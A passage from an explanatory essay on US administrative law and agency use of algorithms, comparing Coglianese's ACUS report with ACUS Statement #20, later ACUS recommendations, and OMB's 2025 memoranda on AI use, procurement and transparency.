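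Protection therefore depends mostly on audits, which measure results regardless of anyone's intent. But an audit doesn't force the agency to act. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that knowing a policy will hurt a group is not the same as intending it, so an agency could read the table above, keep the model and still win an equal protection case. Audits protect people better if the agency commits in advance to suspend the system if the audit finds a specified result. Ordinary administrative law may also help, because an agency that ignored its own audit would struggle to show that it had made a reasoned decision. In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, Engstrom and Ho (2020) argue that administrative law is far more likely than constitutional law to shape how agencies use algorithms, although they think its current doctrines fall short.

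### What to put in the contract

An agency that buys its system cannot do any of this testing unless the seller cooperates. The 2020 report advises, in one sentence, that agencies contracting out should make sure they can access and disclose enough information about the algorithm, the data and the validation results.

Houston's school district used a private firm's algorithm to evaluate teachers and relied on the scores when deciding whether to dismiss them. The teachers' union sued, and the firm claimed its method as a trade secret, so the district couldn't produce the information it needed to defend itself. In 2017 a federal court let the union's due process claim go to a jury. Coglianese and Erik Lampmann, a lawyer, use the case to argue that secrecy is a danger to the buyer of an algorithm as well as to the people it is used to evaluate.

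Coglianese and Lampmann (2021), in *Contracting for Algorithmic Accountability*, propose terms for government contracts with algorithm vendors. The vendor should supply enough information to show what the algorithm's goal is, that it works correctly, and that the agency is using it as intended. They argue that the core of the objective function can't be a trade secret, since the government chose the goal. Validation results show how well a system performs without revealing how the firm built it, and letting people check their own data reveals nothing about the design. The firm could keep its source code secret but would agree in advance to let a judge inspect protected material in private.

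Other contract terms would require vendors to report security breaches and forbid them from keeping personal data for other business purposes, even with the names removed. The contract could also forbid unnecessary predictions about people's private characteristics. Vendors would write impact statements describing what might go wrong and how they would prevent it, and auditors would check compliance perhaps once or twice a year. Coglianese and Lampmann admit that this could become a formality, especially if the vendor pays its own auditor.

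An agency can ask for these terms only if it has bargaining power, which Coglianese thinks governments usually have. The terms also suit custom-built systems, the report's main concern, better than finished products that vendors sell to everyone. A small agency buying a general-purpose language model is in a weaker position than New York City commissioning a risk score.

### Who makes the policy choices

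Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that designing a machine-learning system involves making policy, and that buying one through ordinary procurement leaves that policy to the vendor. Better contract terms don't fully answer this objection. Someone has to choose what the system optimizes, which data it learns from and how it weighs one kind of mistake against another. In the invented example, a different cutoff might turn some wrongful denials into wrongful grants. How many wrongful grants to accept to avoid one wrongful denial depends on the purpose of the benefit, and an engineer has no special authority to decide that.

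Procurement rules are meant to secure things like a good price and fair competition among bidders. Usually only a losing competitor can challenge the contract, and the public has no right to comment. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records about six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, supplied both the algorithm and substantial detail about its development. Most had no record of what problem the model was supposed to address or how to tell whether it had succeeded.

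Coglianese partly answers this by proposing to open a system's design to public comment and expert review. Mulligan and Bamberger want something similar, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. Coglianese, however, mentions public comment mainly to show that due process is no great obstacle to automation. Mulligan and Bamberger argue that a system is arbitrary, and therefore unlawful, if nobody in government has reasoned through its policy choices.

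Their diagnosis is more convincing than his reassurance, because the agencies in the records study could not have asked for comment on choices they didn't know about. If comment comes after the agency has signed the contract, changing the objective may mean paying for a new system. The agency should therefore consult before it invites bids, and again when test results show the trade-offs. Coglianese and Lampmann partly address this by suggesting that contracts require vendors to take part in public consultation. They think Boston would have benefited from holding listening sessions with parents, and requiring its contractor to help, before it redesigned its school bus schedules.

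### What the public can see

Coglianese divides transparency into two kinds. Fishbowl transparency lets the public see the information an agency holds and the meetings where it makes decisions. Reasoned transparency requires the agency to give adequate reasons for a decision.

Neither the law nor good sense requires full transparency. If a tax agency published exactly how its software picks returns to audit, cheats would learn to avoid the signs it looks for. The Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records, has exceptions for law enforcement strategies and trade secrets. In 2017 a New York City Council member proposed making the city's vendors publish their source code. Firms and city officials objected, and the city set up a task force instead.

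In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing, the defendant argued that due process entitled him to more information about how the tool worked. The court disagreed. It let the company keep its method secret and thought it enough that the defendant could check the personal information behind his score. Mulligan and Bamberger point out that the company treated men and women differently in some way, but the courts never established how, and no record suggests that Wisconsin had ever considered the question.

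*Loomis* is weak support for secrecy where an algorithm has a larger role. The score was only one factor in Loomis's sentence, whereas the Houston teachers faced dismissal based on scores they couldn't check. If an agency let software decide claims by itself, a court would probably find the Houston case more relevant, though neither decision binds courts nationwide.

### Is validation a reason?

Reasoned transparency is harder to achieve, because a machine-learning model doesn't produce reasons. Coglianese thinks agencies can meet the requirement by explaining in general terms how they designed the algorithm, disclosing its objective and showing that it works as intended. He compares the algorithm to a thermometer. An official who fines a company for storing perishable food too warm needs to know that the thermometer is accurate, but doesn't need to know how it works.

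This works well for software that helps an agency choose whom to inspect, because the inspector still has to find a violation, and that finding supplies the reason for the penalty. It works much less well when software denies someone's claim. A thermometer measures one fact, which the company can check with a second thermometer, and the official applies a published rule to it. A model used to decide eligibility combines the facts and the rule in a single result, and the claimant has nothing to check it with.

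In the invented example, the model denies 6,200 claims and is wrong about 500 of them, or 8%. A rejected claimant who is told that the system is 92% accurate still can't tell whether she is one of the 500. If the agency told her that its records show ten months of work when the law requires twelve, she could find the missing pay slips. Coglianese mentions a technique that estimates how much each variable contributed to an individual prediction, which might point her toward the right document. But the technique describes the model's calculation, and a variable that contributed heavily, such as "age" or "postal code", may have nothing to do with the legal test.

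Some statutes require agencies to explain individual decisions. When the Social Security Administration rejects a disability claim, for example, it must discuss the evidence and give its reasons in language the claimant can understand. A validation study can't do that, however good it is. General validation can justify adopting a tool for such decisions, but an official, or software that applies the rules explicitly, still has to explain the individual result.

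### Deference after *Loper Bright*

Coglianese expects courts to be lenient about algorithms because they already defer to agencies on complex technical matters. He cites *Baltimore Gas* (1983), in which the Supreme Court accepted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predictions about the long-term storage of nuclear waste. Since he wrote, however, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) has ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

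The decision explicitly left in place deference to agencies on facts and policy. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), a case about environmental review, the Court again told judges to give substantial deference to agencies' technical judgments. A court should therefore be reluctant to second-guess an agency's choice of algorithm or its measurement of the error rate. But an objective function can also embed an interpretation of the statute. If the law grants benefits to people who are "unable to work" and the model predicts who will have no earnings next year, the agency has interpreted the phrase, and a judge can reject that interpretation even if the model's predictions are accurate.

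Courts may also become less tolerant of systems they can't understand. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, interprets the Supreme Court's recent decisions as an effort to shrink government back to a size outsiders can understand. If he is right, opaque software will make judges more suspicious of agencies. Even under the older approach, courts deferred only if the agency had exercised some judgment. The nuclear regulators in *Baltimore Gas* had studied the uncertainties and explained their assumptions, whereas most of the agencies in Brauneis and Goodman's study couldn't say what their models were for.

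## How ACUS's own guidance and federal rules compare with the report

ACUS was already drafting its own guidance when Coglianese finished his report. It adopted Statement #20, "Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence", at a meeting on 16–17 December 2020, about a week after the date of his final version. In *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), ACUS noted that the Statement isn't binding and that agencies would decide whether to follow it.

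An ad hoc committee wrote the Statement. ACUS's project page, *Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), lists agendas for committee meetings on 23 October, 9 November and 4 December 2020. Coglianese's draft is dated 19 October and his final version 8 December, so the committee must have worked mainly from the draft.

ACUS also had a second report, by a team from Stanford and New York University. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020) examined how agencies were using AI. The team surveyed the 142 most significant federal departments, agencies and sub-agencies, found that 45% had tried AI or machine learning, and wrote case studies of the leading users. Coglianese's framework is meant to help officials decide whether a particular use is desirable, a question on which the team took no general position.

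Some of the team's findings affect how widely Coglianese's advice applies. Its computer scientists rated only 12% of the uses as highly sophisticated, although they had too little public information to be sure about many of them. Deep learning models that nobody can explain may therefore have been less common in 2020 than Coglianese's discussion suggests. Agencies' own technologists had built 53% of the uses, so advice about contractors applied to at most about half of them.

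### Where the Statement and the report differ

ACUS cites both reports in one footnote as sources for the Statement, but doesn't link either to specific advice. It agrees with Coglianese that agencies should weigh the biases of a proposed system against those of the process it would replace, and that the main question in overseeing a system will often be whether it outperforms the alternatives. ACUS adds that the benchmark may be the status quo or "some hypothetical state of affairs". This improves on the report because an agency can then compare software with disability hearings it has tried to improve, as well as with its current ones.

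ACUS is also firmer about trade secrets. Coglianese advises agencies to make sure they can get and disclose enough information from a contractor. ACUS says they shouldn't sign a contract for a proprietary system unless they are confident that people inside and outside the agency will have adequate access to information about it. Houston's school district would not have met this standard, since neither the district nor its teachers could check the scores. But ACUS doesn't define "adequate", so a vendor might argue that a list of inputs and an accuracy rate are enough.

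ACUS is also concerned that staff will rely too much on a system and miss its mistakes. It considers this risk acceptable in some settings, such as when a recent test has shown that the system is significantly better than the alternatives. But if officials follow the software by reflex, their discretion passes in practice to whoever designed it. Mulligan and Bamberger make this objection about procurement, and it also applies to the daily use of a system. ACUS warns that if a system narrows officials' discretion, people could challenge it as a legislative rule adopted without public comment.

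The ACUS Statement and Coglianese's report differ most on whether an agency may turn down a more accurate system. ACUS accepts that an agency may want people to make some decisions "for reasons wholly apart from decisional accuracy", and suggests considering whether the public would see a system as unfair or inhumane. For example, parents might reasonably want a person to decide whether to take their child into care, even if software made slightly fewer mistakes. Coglianese's table can account for this concern, since one of his criteria is whether people feel well served, but enough pluses on other criteria could outweigh it. Under the Statement, an agency could treat the concern as decisive.

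ACUS doesn't explain how to weigh such concerns against speed, cost or consistency. Mark Thomson and John Cooney, who both worked at ACUS, defend this omission in The Regulatory Review's *Using Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Agencies*. They argue that the right balance is a policy question for each agency, because agencies have different priorities and constraints. They add that the committee avoided advice about specific tools because it would soon go out of date, and relied instead on lasting principles such as accountability and giving reasons.

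The point about going out of date has held up. One of the most dated parts of the Statement is a footnote directing agencies to 18F, a government technology office that closed in 2025. But the number of wrongful denials an agency should accept to shorten a queue by a month doesn't depend on the technology, so the risk of going out of date can't justify leaving out how to weigh such factors. The argument that agencies differ is stronger, because ACUS couldn't sensibly set the same trade-off for disability benefits and pilots' licenses. ACUS could still have asked each agency to write down its own trade-offs and publish its reasons, which would have left the policy choice with the agency.

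### Whether a right to override protects anyone

Coglianese's grid shows less legal risk for an agency when its officials can overrule the software, and many governments treat that power as the main safeguard for the public. Ben Green examined such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He argues that these policies can also do harm, because having a human reviewer makes a faulty system seem acceptable.

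The invented benefits model from the discussion of testing shows how an honest review can achieve little. Suppose an official checks all 6,200 denials, catches one in five of the 500 wrong ones and mistakenly reverses one in fifty of the rest. The official corrects 100 wrongful denials but creates 114 wrongful grants, so the total number of errors rises from 800 to 814. The review may still be worthwhile, since losing a benefit can hurt a claimant far more than a wrongful grant hurts the taxpayer. But 400 eligible people are still denied benefits, even though a person checked each decision.

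An agency can measure whether its reviewers are exercising judgment. Engstrom and colleagues suggest setting aside a random sample of cases for people to decide, as a benchmark for the tool. If officials who haven't seen the tool's answer would disagree with it in 15% of cases, but those who have seen it overrule it in only 2%, the answer is strongly influencing them. This influence could improve decisions if the tool is right more often than they are, so the agency also needs experts to establish the correct results. The sample also keeps some staff in practice, which would help if the agency had to withdraw the system.

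An appeal can do more than a routine check because the claimant can add evidence that wasn't in the file. But to do that, she needs to know what went wrong, so the override is a poor substitute for an explanation.

### ACUS's later advice

ACUS has since made recommendations about particular tasks. Recommendation 2021-1 is about managing mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments on proposed rules. Recommendation 2022-3 covers automated legal guidance, such as chatbots that answer the public's questions about the law. Recommendation 2023-3, printed in ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2023), encourages agencies to consider using algorithmic tools to find outdated rules and typographical errors, but doesn't cover harder questions such as which rules to strengthen or repeal.

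Recommendation 2024-5, *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), is about detecting, investigating and prosecuting violations. ACUS does cite Coglianese's report here, but only in a footnote for the observation that AI had made some of its most substantial inroads in enforcement. ACUS used the report as a source of facts, and the citation isn't evidence that it adopted the framework. Even so, the recommendation lists considerations that would fit easily into one of Coglianese's tables, including accuracy, efficiency, harmful bias, whether officials can explain the output, and whether the public will think the agency fair.

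ACUS's most specific advice is about notice. When an agency tells a person or company about an action it has taken in an investigation, inspection, audit or prosecution, it should say whether an algorithmic tool provided a "meaningful basis" for that action. The agency should also list these tools on its website, with information about their data, and give people a way to complain about the tools.

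This requires more than Coglianese's comparison with a thermometer would. The owner of a factory chosen for inspection would learn that software had a part in the selection, and could ask whether it keeps selecting small firms. Engstrom and colleagues had warned that it might, because large firms can afford computer scientists to work out what a model flags and avoid it.

ACUS doesn't define "meaningful basis". Suppose a score moves a factory from 40th to third on an inspector's list, and the inspector reads the file before deciding to go. The agency could plausibly say that the file, not the score, was the basis for the decision.

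ACUS is studying how agencies process public comments on proposed rules. The project description in Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026) includes the use of AI to receive, analyze and respond to comments. ACUS has asked for public views by 28 December 2026, according to a listing of federal notices in PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026). The project's consultants will take part in a full ACUS meeting in December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies that already sort comments with language models must wait at least a year for any recommendation from the project.

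### What agencies must do

All of this is advice, while the binding rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and manage their work. In April 2025, OMB issued memoranda M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it, which replaced the Biden administration's M-24-10 and M-24-18. The Federation of American Scientists sees similar elements in the old and new rules on use, but considers the new approach more flexible and more dependent on each agency. OMB cites neither ACUS nor Coglianese in the 2025 memoranda, so similarities between the rules and the report are not evidence that the report influenced them.

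The strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI. In *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), OMB defines this as AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on matters such as people's rights, safety or access to benefits. Decisions about benefits, asylum and pretrial release are among those it presumes to be high-impact. The main duties compare with Coglianese's advice as follows:

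| | Coglianese | OMB, for high-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Before use** | Test on past cases, and possibly run the system alongside officials | Test in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes |
| **Comparison** | Judge the system against the human status quo | Compare its expected benefits with existing processes in a written impact assessment |
| **Approval** | Weigh the ratings on several criteria | Get a review from someone in the agency who didn't help develop it, and a signature accepting the risk |
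| **After launch** | Evaluate early, then check each upgrade | Monitor for harm, and reassess after significant changes |
| **Individual cases** | Explain the system in general terms and show that it works | Offer timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |

OMB's rules match the report most closely on comparing AI with the existing process. They require agencies to consider the effects of *not* using AI, which is in line with Coglianese's point that the existing process has drawbacks too, but they don't require the AI system to outperform that process. An agency must stop using a high-impact system if it can't properly mitigate the risks, but the agency decides what counts as proper mitigation.

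Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Small, short pilot programs are exempt if the officer approves them. The rules don't cover national security systems. OMB also states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant probably can't win a case just by showing that the agency skipped a test.

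Human involvement matters less in OMB's policy than in Coglianese's grid. Under OMB's policy, a system can be high-impact whether or not an official oversees the decision. But it has to be a "principal basis" for that decision, which gives agencies a reason to describe their software as only support. OMB presumes that AI for pre-employment screening is high-impact when it is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management said that AI used to support the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the high-impact category, as FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports. Whether an applicant gets the extra protection may therefore depend on how much the official relies on the software, which is hard to observe.

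According to ACUS, the 2024 rules included notice that an agency was using AI, and practices for assessing and reducing unequal effects on different groups. OMB's current list of minimum practices includes neither. Agencies must still assess the effects on civil rights and plan for risks such as unlawful discrimination. But an agency using the invented model might conclude that its treatment of group B was lawful because nobody intended it, and a claimant can appeal a denial without learning that software was involved.

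In The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*, Kazia Nowacki, ACUS's deputy research director, presents Recommendation 2024-5 as consistent with the new rules. An agency can follow both, but ACUS now asks for notice that OMB's minimum practices don't require.

### Contracts and language models

The procurement rules are more detailed than Coglianese's single sentence on the subject, and closer to the terms that he and Lampmann later proposed. Under OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), contracts must let the agency test and monitor a system regularly. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must choose data that the vendor can't see and that resemble the real cases as closely as possible. This is a good rule, because a vendor that has seen the test can build a system to pass it. Vendors also can't use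 an agency's non-public data to train commercial products without the agency's explicit consent.

OMB asks for less disclosure than ACUS did. Under OMB's rule, a contract must not stop the agency from sharing the vendor's test results internally. Statement #20 called for people outside the agency to have adequate information too, and Coglianese wanted agencies to be able to disclose it. An agency can still negotiate for public disclosure, but a vendor that refuses does not break OMB's rule.

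OMB added rules for language models in December 2025. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires contracts to address two principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, user guides, a way to report bad outputs, and the summary documents known as model, system or data cards, which often describe training, known risks and test scores. Agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

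These requirements strengthen a small agency's position when it buys a finished product, because every agency now has to ask for the same basic documents. But OMB acknowledges that an agency buying through a reseller may get only what the original developer is willing to share. The requirements also deal mainly with political bias. A model could answer questions about elections impartially and still misread the medical records of one group of claimants, so the agency needs to test the model on its own cases.

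### Public inventories

Each agency must also list its uses of AI at least once a year and publish a version of the list, although OMB exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. President Trump first ordered such inventories in December 2020, days before Coglianese completed his report. As the advocacy group Public Citizen points out, Congress then wrote the requirement into the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, so OMB can't abolish it just by replacing a memorandum.

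An inventory provides what Coglianese calls fishbowl transparency. A rejected claimant can learn from it that the agency uses a model, but not why the model counted against her. A less prominent OMB rule comes closer to reasoned transparency. When an agency waives a safeguard, or decides that a use OMB presumes to be high-impact is not, it must publish a summary of that decision and its justification.
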